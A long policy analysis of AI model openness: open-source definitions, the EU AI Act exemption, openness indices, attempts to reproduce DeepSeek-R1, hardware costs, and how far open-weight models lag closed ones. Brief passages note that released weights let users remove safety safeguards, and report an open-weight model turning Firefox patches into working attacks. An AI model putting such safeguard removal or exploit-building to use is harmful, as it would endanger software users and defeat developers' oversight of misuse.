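Most of the criticism concerns the permission to withhold training data. The European Open Source AI Index opposes it in a post titled *Why open source generative AI must include full access to training data sources*. Critics argue that without the data, people can't fully study a model, because they can't search the data for benchmark questions, private information or the source of a bias. They also can't remove a faulty part of the dataset and retrain the model, which limits their freedom to modify it.

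The initiative answers that developers often can't lawfully share data that they can lawfully use. Privacy rules protect medical records, and separate arrangements protect much Indigenous knowledge. According to an article from All Things Open, the EU's copyright exceptions for text and data mining allow developers to train on copyrighted works but not to redistribute them. Material in the public domain in one country may also be under copyright in another. The initiative argues that if the definition required all the data, open-source AI would be limited to a tiny niche of models trained on open data, while companies with closed models could keep using everything else.

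The Open Source Initiative also disputes that training data is a model's source code. Its volunteers concluded that the code for training and data processing mattered more than the data for modifying a system. This reasonably describes how most people adapt models, but it doesn't address the critics' point about studying them.

Some people object that the definition already asks for too much. A presentation by OSPO Alliance (2025) summarised the argument that thousands of people have modified Llama without its training code or data-processing code. None of the top commercial releases met the definition, so the label may have little influence on the companies that make them. But the Llama derivatives show only that weights are enough for many modifications, not that people can inspect the model's training or change decisions that Meta made early in it.

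Free-software advocates have taken less predictable positions. The same presentation quotes the Free Software Foundation, which would call an application nonfree if its developer withheld personal medical data, but thinks that using the application could still be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy was unsure whether respecting users' rights always requires public training data, and he expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

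### A model trained on medical records

Suppose a hospital trains a language model to summarise patients' notes. Half of its training text comes from public medical papers and half from two million confidential patient records. The hospital publishes the weights and all its code under Apache 2.0. It lists the papers and describes the records in detail, including the years and departments they came from, the patients' ages and sexes, and how staff selected notes and removed names.

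The model could pass the Open Source AI Definition but would fail a rule that requires all the data. Both results are consistent with the same facts, so it helps to look at what another hospital could do with the release.

The second hospital could run the model, share it and fine-tune it on its own patients' notes. It could also use the published code to train a new model on the public papers, with or without its own records. The initiative considers a similar case in its answers, where it says the description should let a hospital build a dataset with an identical structure from its own patients. The initiative's argument is therefore strong for adaptation.

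The critics are right that the freedom to study is incomplete. Suppose the model often leaves chest pain out of its summaries when the patient is a woman. The description might provide a clue by showing that only 30% of the records came from women. But the cause could instead be that doctors at the first hospital recorded women's symptoms differently, and nobody could establish that without reading the notes. Outsiders also couldn't check whether the description was accurate, or whether records used to test the model had been in its training data.

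A stricter definition would not fix this, because the hospital still couldn't publish the records. The hospital would lose the label, and with it one reason to document the data so carefully. It could help outsiders more by letting approved auditors examine the records under confidentiality rules, although neither definition requires that.

The case also shows two weaknesses in the initiative's position. One is that the definition doesn't say how close results must be to count as "substantially equivalent", or how to measure them. If the second hospital follows the description and gets a worse model, the cause may be an inadequate description or different patients.

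Weights can also contain private data. A model trained on patients' notes might reproduce some of them, as Llama 3.1 70B reproduced text from a *Harry Potter* book. A hospital that can't lawfully share its records needs to check whether it can lawfully share weights trained on them.

The exception is much harder to defend for a company that keeps its data secret for commercial reasons. The initiative allows developers to withhold data only if it "cannot be shared for explainable reasons", but nobody is responsible for checking the explanation. A company could cite copyright to withhold a web dataset when its main concern is that rivals would copy the selection. On paper, the exception is still narrower than it may seem, because the company would have to describe the data fully and publish the code that processed it, which most companies with open-weight models don't do either.

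### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that overlaps heavily with foundation models. A provider is normally the organisation that develops or commissions a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. As a rough guide, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video.

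The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists five basic duties. The open-source exemption removes three of them.

| Duty | Does an exempt open-source provider still have it? |
| --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | No |
| Appoint an EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | No |
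| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the current legal text, lists the conditions that exempt a provider from the documentation duties. The provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it, but does not have to publish the training data or training code.

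The exemption is based on the claims that open-source models support research and innovation, and that publishing these items makes a model highly transparent. The second claim is doubtful, because several developers with open weights scored poorly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The documentation for authorities must cover the training process, data, computing power and energy use, most of which outsiders can't determine from the weights. A provider can therefore be exempt from giving the regulator information it has never published.

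The Commission partly concedes this, explaining that those two duties remain because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or compliance with copyright law.

### The licence, public information and money

The Act's conditions are brief, so in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines explaining how it interprets them. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

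A licence may require users to credit the developer or to release modified versions under similar terms. It does not qualify if it has any of these restrictions:

- People may use the model only for research or other non-commercial purposes.
- They may not redistribute it.
- They need a further licence once they have more than a certain number of users.
- They need a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

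The Commission is less clear about bans on harmful uses. One paragraph of the guidelines rules out all restrictions on use except those concerning attribution and redistribution. A later paragraph allows specific safety terms where a use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. A RAIL licence, which the Open Source Initiative would reject, might therefore qualify under EU law, though each restriction would need its own assessment. A ban on using a model to plan attacks would be much easier to justify than a ban on all military use, such as the one in DeepSeek-V3's original licence.

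The public information about using the model must cover its inputs and outputs, capabilities and limits, and the technical means for building it into other systems. This is less than a good model card contains, and a provider that wants people to adopt its model would probably publish most of it anyway.

The provider also can't make money from access to the model. The Commission rules out charging a price, making the model free for academics but paid for businesses, requiring a support contract, and offering the model only on the provider's own website if that website charges users or shows them paid advertisements. The provider can still sell optional services, such as hosting or a premium version, as long as the original weights remain free to download.

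Collecting personal data also counts as payment, unless the provider uses it only for security and gains nothing commercially. This could affect gated models on Hugging Face, whose developers collect users' email addresses. A developer may keep the exemption if it uses the addresses to screen out dangerous users, but probably loses it if it adds them to a marketing list, even if everyone gets the weights and the licence is Apache 2.0.

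### When a model is too powerful for the exemption

Open-source providers lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category.

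A common rough estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest Olmo 3, this gives 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well above the level for a general-purpose model but about a ninth of the systemic-risk threshold.

Providers of models above the threshold have all five basic duties, whatever their licence. They must also test their models for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The last duty is hard to apply to open weights, because a provider can't protect a file from theft after publishing it. The provider can still protect its own systems and the weights before release.

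The Open Source AI Definition has no equivalent limit. The initiative regards safety rules as a separate matter, so a model can become more powerful without losing the label. Under the Act, a developer could release two models with identical licences and documentation and get the exemption only for the smaller one.

### The law in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the articles containing the exemption. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties for general-purpose models kept their original schedule. The main delays were for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

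Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026. It can now request information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office expects to use its formal powers when voluntary discussions with a company are not enough.

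The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that providers that put a model on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, including by publishing the training summary on the official template.

### Llama and Mixtral under the exemption

Llama 4's licence does not qualify, because the Commission specifically rules out user thresholds such as Meta's 700 million, even though Meta's affects only a few companies.

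Removing the threshold might not be enough. Excluding EU users from the multimodal models is hard to reconcile with a right of access for anyone interested. Meta's ban on fake reviews would be difficult to defend as a response to a serious threat to public safety. The rule that derived models must have names beginning with "Llama" is less clearly a problem, because it resembles attribution.

Mixtral 8x7B has a permissive licence but undisclosed training data. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows all the necessary uses, its weights are free, and Mistral has described its architecture and published instructions for running it. Mistral can also sell API access, because nobody has to buy that access to use the model. Mixtral is also unlikely to pass the systemic-risk threshold. Even counting all of its roughly 47 billion parameters, it would have needed about 35 trillion training tokens to pass it,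 six times as many as Olmo 3.

Mixtral therefore probably qualifies for the EU exemption, although it failed the Open Source Initiative's review. Mistral must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of Mixtral's training data, but the summary isn't due until August 2027 because Mixtral came out in December 2023. A new model with the same licence would need a summary immediately. A summary written for the Act might list the kinds of sources the developer used without enough detail to rebuild the dataset.

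Conversely, a developer could meet the Open Source AI Definition in full and lose the exemption because its model was too large. Since meeting one test doesn't guarantee meeting the other, a company that calls its model "open source" in Europe should say which test it means.

### The case for looking only at weights

Both tests require more than downloadable weights. The best argument for a threshold based on weights alone is that a developer can't undo their release. It can later add a missing model card, publish its data or relax its licence, as Microsoft did with Phi-2. But if it deletes the weights from Hugging Face, people who have already downloaded them can keep sharing them.

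This was central to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. The agency wrote it because President Biden had asked, in an executive order, about the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. It received 332 public comments.

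NTIA explains that releasing weights lets people customise a model in ways the developer didn't plan, including by removing its safeguards. They can also run it on their own computers, which keeps their data private but prevents the developer from monitoring misuse. Once the weights are released, the developer "cannot rescind access to the weights". For example, Mistral released Mixtral through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another, so no single website could withdraw it.

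A licence doesn't give a developer back control over weights it has published. Meta can require a user who breaches Llama 4's terms to delete the model, but it has no reliable way to find every copy. For a government worried about misuse, a model with public weights and a strict licence is therefore much closer to an Apache-licensed model than to one behind an API. Training data and documentation matter less to this risk, because people can usually misuse a finished model without them.

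The test is also easy to apply. Anyone can check whether a file can be downloaded, whereas people can disagree about whether a description of training data is detailed enough.

Still, the line isn't perfectly sharp. NTIA points out that the largest models usually need commercial data centres, so legal requests to remove them may have some effect. A developer can also give the weights to approved researchers first and to the public later. Besides weights, the agency used size and capability as criteria. Its report covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The agency also recognises that openness is a spectrum that includes code, data and documentation.

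Identifying the models with public weights also did not settle what the government should do about them. NTIA compared their risks with those of closed models and other existing technology, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict the weights at that time, but to collect evidence, define warning signs and be ready to act.

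One measurement it recommended was the time between a new capability appearing in a leading closed model and in an open one. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated this lag at about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. If that is right, the government has only a few months after a dangerous capability appears in a closed model to decide whether to restrict the release of open-weight models that have it. Mozilla also reported that Washington had recently debated a ban, apparently on open-weight models, and decided against it.

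## The same models under different trackers

A test based only on weights would put Ai2's Olmo 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1, IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama 4 in one category, and OpenAI's o3, whose weights the company keeps on its own servers, in the other. The three indices draw much finer distinctions among these six models and rank them in different orders.

| Model | European Open Source AI Index, August 2026 | Artificial Analysis Openness Index, version 1.0, December 2026 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 |
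| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 | 4th of 123 | 89 | Developer not eligible |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61st | About 39 | Not the model assessed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66th | At least 33 | 32 |
| Granite | 71st (version 4.0) | At least 33 | 95 (version 3.3) |
| Llama 4 | 86th | At least 22 | 31 |
| o3 | Not covered | 6 | 35 |

In the middle column, only the scores for Olmo 3 and o3 are published totals. The score for gpt-oss-120b is an estimate from its grades, and the minimum scores count only the weights and their licence. DeepSeek-R1's MIT licence and Granite's Apache 2.0 licence earn all 6 availability points, out of 18 points overall, while Llama 4 earns 4. Artificial Analysis gives DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model, 2 points for describing its methods. If R1 received the same 2 points and no others, it would have 8 of 18 points, a score of 44.

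The other trackers and definitions use categories. The next table applies their published rules to the same models, so its entries are not official classifications.

| Model | Ecosystem Graphs, 2024 | Epoch's access types, 2026 | Model Openness Framework, 2024 | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 | Open | Open weights (unrestricted) | Class I, if its documents have open licences | Probably passes |
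| gpt-oss-120b | Open | Open weights (unrestricted) | Class III at most | Fails |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Open weights (unrestricted) | Class III at most | Fails |
| Granite 4.0 | Open | Open weights (unrestricted) | Class III at most | Probably fails |
| Llama 4 | Open | Open weights (restricted use) | No class | Fails |
| o3 | Limited | API access | No class | Fails |

To reach Class III, the three models marked "Class III at most" would need a document that counts as a data card, the same problem that made Mixtral hard to classify. An earlier OLMo model passed the volunteer review for the Open Source AI Definition, and Ai2 has released the same kinds of material for Olmo 3.

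None of these labels directly answers what an outsider can do with a model. The third table does.

| Model | Inspect | Adapt | Reproduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 | Weights, training data, code, checkpoints and logs | Fine-tune it, or restart training from an earlier stage | Yes, with enough computing power |
| gpt-oss-120b | Weights and architecture, but not the data | Fine-tune it | No |
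| DeepSeek-R1 | Weights and a description of the method, but not the data | Fine-tune it, or train smaller models on its outputs | Only parts of the method, with other data |
| Granite 4.0 | Weights and some of the data | Fine-tune it | No, because some data is internal |
| Llama 4 | Weights and an outline of the data sources | Fine-tune it under Meta's terms | No |
| o3 | Behaviour, with the raw reasoning hidden | Only in ways OpenAI allows | No |

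### Granite's 95 points and its 71st place

IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the Transparency Index, 23 points more than any other company, but Granite is only 71st in the European index, mainly because the two indices cover different developers. The Transparency Index ranked 13 companies and left out nonprofits and universities, which made most of the models at the top of the European ranking.

Seven companies have models with the same brand name in both indices. The Transparency Index ranks them in the order IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI. The European index ranks them in the order DeepSeek (for R1), IBM, Meta, AI21 Labs, Mistral, Alibaba (for Qwen) and xAI. IBM drops only from first to second. The rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.79, where 1 means identical orders. The two rankings are more alike than Granite's results suggest, though seven companies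 are too few to prove much, especially since the indices often assessed different versions.

IBM's 63-point lead over DeepSeek in the Transparency Index is harder to reconcile with the European index, where IBM's Granite is slightly behind DeepSeek's R1.

The results differ partly because the indices assessed different versions. The Transparency Index credited IBM with releasing code that others could use to train Granite 3.3. For Granite 4.0 H Small, the European Open Source AI Index found no training code, no documentation of that code and no datasheet, and noted that IBM's paper was forthcoming. That leaves nothing to grade in five of the 12 dimensions: training code, code documentation, preprint, peer-reviewed paper and datasheet. If the dimensions have equal weight, Granite 4.0 can score at most 7 out of 12. If the index had found fully documented training code, the maximum would be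 9.

The criteria account for much of the rest. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM gets a point for explaining that it does not train Granite on prompts from watsonx, its AI service for businesses. A developer can also get a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can opt out. These answers are useful to customers and publishers, but they don't make any more of the model available. The European index has no equivalent questions.

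Weighting also affects a model's score. The two kinds of paper make up a sixth of the European index's dimensions, and Granite 4.0 had neither. If the index left out those dimensions, Granite's maximum score would be 7 out of 10 instead of 7 out of 12.

IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* says the Granite models hold the top place in Stanford's index, but the index ranks companies rather than models, and it assessed only Granite 3.3. According to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, IBM released Granite 4.2 on August 25, 2026, with more detailed documentation of its training data, including token counts for four of its five pre-training phases. The European index updated its list two days later but still gave a Granite 4.0 model as the base. A buyer considering Granite 4.2 therefore can't rely on either index's result.

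### Two other odd results

gpt-oss-120b is ten places above Granite in the European index, although OpenAI disclosed less about its data. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry from December 2025 has nothing under training data, training code or datasheet. But it cites OpenAI's model card as evidence for both the hardware architecture and the preprint, while Granite has no preprint. One document can thus improve a model's grade on more than one dimension.

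The ten-place gap may also reflect only a small difference in score. The models around gpt-oss and Granite are listed in runs of reverse alphabetical order (if capitals sort before lower-case letters, as in many computer systems). If the models in each run are tied, gpt-oss is only two steps in score above Granite.

OpenAI's o3 scored higher than both DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 in the Transparency Index, but it has the lowest score on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis's Openness Index. Open weights count for very little in the Transparency Index and much more in the Openness Index. The three-point difference between o3 and R1 in the Transparency Index is too small to mean much. OpenAI also wrote its own report, which usually raises a company's score, while the index's researchers wrote DeepSeek's.

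OpenAI's score of 35 does not cover gpt-oss, because Stanford CRFM lists o3 as the model assessed. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 under Apache 2.0 and a separate usage policy, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Like Mistral, OpenAI therefore appears in the index as a closed-weight developer even though it has open-weight models.

### What people can do with Olmo 3's data

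Olmo 3 scores high because it comes with materials that most developers withhold, especially the training data. One use of the data is to find where a model's words may have come from.

OLMoTrace, Ai2's tool for this, takes a finished answer and finds the longest stretches of it that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the longer and rarer ones, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by their relevance to the whole conversation. When Liu and colleagues tested the tool on an earlier OLMo model, it searched about 4.6 trillion tokens in 4.5 seconds on average. In one example, the steps the model wrote out for a combinatorics problem appeared word for word in its training data.

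Such a match shows that the text was available to the model during training, but not that it caused the answer. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by the results when he asked Olmo 3 to write a conference biography of him. The model invented parts of his career, and the documents OLMoTrace highlighted had nothing to do with him and seemed only to share phrases with the answer. The tool is more useful for finding the source of a quotation or a distinctive calculation than for working out why a model made something up.

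Public training data also lets researchers check whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training. They can search the datasets for long sequences of words from each question, then read the matching documents to see whether the answers are there too. This search can show that an exact question was absent, which nobody can establish from the weights alone, but it can miss a paraphrase or a translation.

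Ai2 also tested for this problem indirectly, by rewarding Olmo 3's answers at random during reinforcement learning. Random rewards had raised the scores of some models with undisclosed training data, but they did not raise Olmo 3's. This supports Ai2's claim that it had removed test questions from the data. An outsider who doubts the result can search Olmo 3's training data, which isn't possible with gpt-oss or DeepSeek-R1.

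### Attempts to rebuild DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 with a paper explaining how it trained the model to reason, but it did not release the training data or code. Artificial Analysis later praised R1 as a transparent release that shared the "how" of the model. Several teams tried to follow DeepSeek's explanation, and their results show that it left out a lot.

The central method is a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward *r*, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training then compares each answer with the others in its group:

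Advantage = (*r* − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer out of four is correct, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others each have about −0.6. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, there is no difference between them to learn from.

In the 2025 paper *DAPO*, Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Their first attempt scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47% after training the same base model. Changing how they handled very long answers and adjusting the training formula raised the score to 42%. Also discarding questions for which the model's answers were all correct or all wrong raised it to 50%, with about half as many training steps as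 DeepSeek had used.

The experiment suggests that the published method left out details that accounted for about 17 percentage points, though some of the difference may have come from the training questions. It doesn't show what DeepSeek did, since the team may have solved the same problems differently. Yu and colleagues released their code and data, so other researchers do not have to repeat the search.

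Hugging Face's Open-R1 project took the easier route of training a small model on R1's outputs. DeepSeek had made several small models this way from about 800,000 examples, which it kept private. Open-R1 published 350,000 examples of its own and used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters. That model scored higher than DeepSeek's equivalent on AIME 2024 (52.7% against 51.3%) but lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems (89.0% against 93.5%).

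This successfully reproduced DeepSeek's small model, but it needed R1 to write the examples. Neither project rebuilt R1, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens that it has not released, and it put the computing cost at about $5.6 million. A team with unlimited money would still lack the data to fully reproduce R1, whereas money is the main obstacle to fully reproducing Olmo 3.

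### The hardware needed to use open weights

Cost can also prevent people from using weights that are already public. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a component from making it accessible. It divides access into resources (the hardware and money a model requires), technical usability (how easily people can operate it) and utility (what they can get from it).

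They compared two open-weight models with two closed ones, choosing the highest-scoring models of each kind on a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Processors needed to run it | 12 H100s | 8 H200s | Provider supplies them | Provider supplies them |
| Approximate price of processors | $300,000 | $256,000 | – | – |
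| API price per million output tokens | $16 | $1.10 | $30 | $15 |
| Users can fine-tune it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Languages listed | 8 | About 70 | 27 | 13 |
| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum context, in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |

Each of Llama's 405 billion parameters takes up two bytes at the original precision, so the weights need 810 gigabytes of memory. A conversation of the maximum length needs another 123 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding both takes 12 of them. At half the precision, eight can hold the weights. Full fine-tuning needs about 3.25 terabytes, or 41 H100s.

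The figures for DeepSeek-V3 are less consistent. Solaiman and colleagues give the model's size as about 1.3 terabytes, which would not fit in the 1.1 terabytes of memory on the recommended eight H200s. But at one byte per parameter, the model's 671 billion parameters would take up about 0.7 terabytes, so the hardware recommendation looks right and the stated size looks too high.

Few people need to buy this equipment, because they can rent processors or pay another company to host the model. $256,000 would buy more than 230 billion output tokens through DeepSeek-V3's API. Buying the hardware makes sense mainly for organisations that use the model heavily, handle confidential data or need a version that never changes.

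Open weights do not guarantee a lower API price either. Llama cost slightly more per output token than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while DeepSeek-V3 cost far less than both. The four models were nearly the same in technical usability. All had a chat interface and an API, though other companies provided Llama's API.

The comparison is least informative about fine-tuning, where all four models get a "yes". A customer fine-tuning GPT-4 has to use OpenAI's service and follow its rules, while someone with Llama's weights can change any part of the network. The table also relies largely on the developers' own documents, so a long list of languages does not show how well a model handles them.

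Hardware requirements vary as much among open-weight models as between open and closed ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100, and Solaiman and colleagues note that a small model trained on R1's outputs can run on a personal computer. A university department could plausibly buy the hardware for gpt-oss, but perhaps not for Llama 3.1 405B. The openness trackers covered here don't record hardware requirements, although these may determine which model the department uses.

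### Whether openness spreads power

The cost of hardware is part of a broader criticism. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that even the most open AI leaves power concentrated in a few large companies. They accept that openness lets people examine, reuse and extend models, but they think it leaves out other things developers need to compete.

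Computing power is the clearest example. Someone with all of a model's data and code still needs processors. These come mostly from Nvidia, and developers often rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Developers also need people to label data and judge the model's answers, and a way to reach customers. The most popular tools for building models, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google. Both are free and open source, but Widder and colleagues argue that they also help Meta and Google, because outsiders learn to build things that fit easily into those companies' products.

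They add that large companies can use the language of openness to influence regulation and get free improvements from outside developers. On this view, a perfect score on an openness index would not show that a model had made the industry less concentrated.

One reply is that people can gain power over the technology without competing with Google. The European Commission's *Europe’s Open-Source AI Landscape* argues that open models help universities, public institutions and businesses use AI without depending on proprietary systems. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. It also cites Switzerland, where a public consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and code.

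These examples are evidence against the claim that openness changes little, but not against the claim that openness is insufficient. The Swiss consortium trained its model on public supercomputers, so it needed publicly funded computing power, which openness could not provide. The disagreement also partly depends on what counts as power. A hospital that runs gpt-oss on its own processor no longer has to accept a provider's price rises or changes to the model. But it still depends on OpenAI for the next version, because OpenAI has not released what others would need to build one.

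### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The distinction between open and closed weights leaves out most of what the indices measure, but it helps researchers estimate how soon the public will be able to download a capability that only closed models have now. They usually do this by finding when a closed model first reached a given open-weight model's score.

Raschka (2026) used this method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with a general capability index from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

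The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and it fell another 29 days behind even though neither Kimi nor Claude Fable 5.1 changed. Measuring the lag at release is therefore fairer. By that measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Ergo was 175. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

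Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026. Epoch's estimates for general capability are shorter. It found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and a lag of four months for January to May 2026. The later gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

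The estimated gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points, and found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. One possible reason is that developers of open-weight models train more on public questions or similar material. For assessing a particular danger, an estimate from tests in that area, preferably private ones, is therefore more useful than a general average.

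These estimates matter most for capabilities that people could misuse, because a developer can't take back weights that others have downloaded. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in its cybersecurity comparison, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. For a team that distributes security updates, the fact that anyone can run the model is far more urgent than whether its training data is public.

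### Kimi K3.1 Pro before its weights came out

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* called the model the company's most capable "open-weight model to date", but said the weights would follow by November 4. Until then, people could use the model only through Moonshot's products and API. Constantin's launch-day article, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), also described it as open-weight.

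Under the usual definition, this was wrong for 12 days. During that time, the model would have counted as limited under Ecosystem Graphs' rules and as API access under Epoch's. A researcher could not have studied its internals, and a company could not have run it on its own computers.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page labeled the model "Proprietary". But when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its capability index on October 27, it named Kimi the top open-weight model and noted that the weights were not yet available.

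The apparent gap between open and closed models was more than twice as large if Kimi was not counted as open. The best closed model scored 58 on the new index and Kimi scored 46, a difference of 12 points. The best models whose weights people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, a difference of 26 points. Artificial Analysis used the 12-point gap in its headline result and reported the 26-point gap beside it.

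The changes to the index also widened the gap. Kimi was 3 points behind on the previous version and 12 points behind after Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests. A reader who compared the two figures might think open-weight models had fallen further behind, although the models were the same.

Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that they were on Hugging Face. Raschka counted Kimi as open from the release of the weights, which gave a lag of 64 days, whereas counting from the launch would have given 52.

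Moonshot had done the same thing in July with Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) called the model "open-weight" in its headline, but explained that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves, because Moonshot did not plan to release the weights until 11 days later.

A developer can miss such a deadline, change the licence or decide that a model is too dangerous to release. Mozilla's September 2026 comparison of leading models handles this better than a yes-or-no label, with a separate category for "Weights promised, not shipped". Trackers with only two categories could get the same benefit by treating a model as closed until its weights are available and recording the date they became available.
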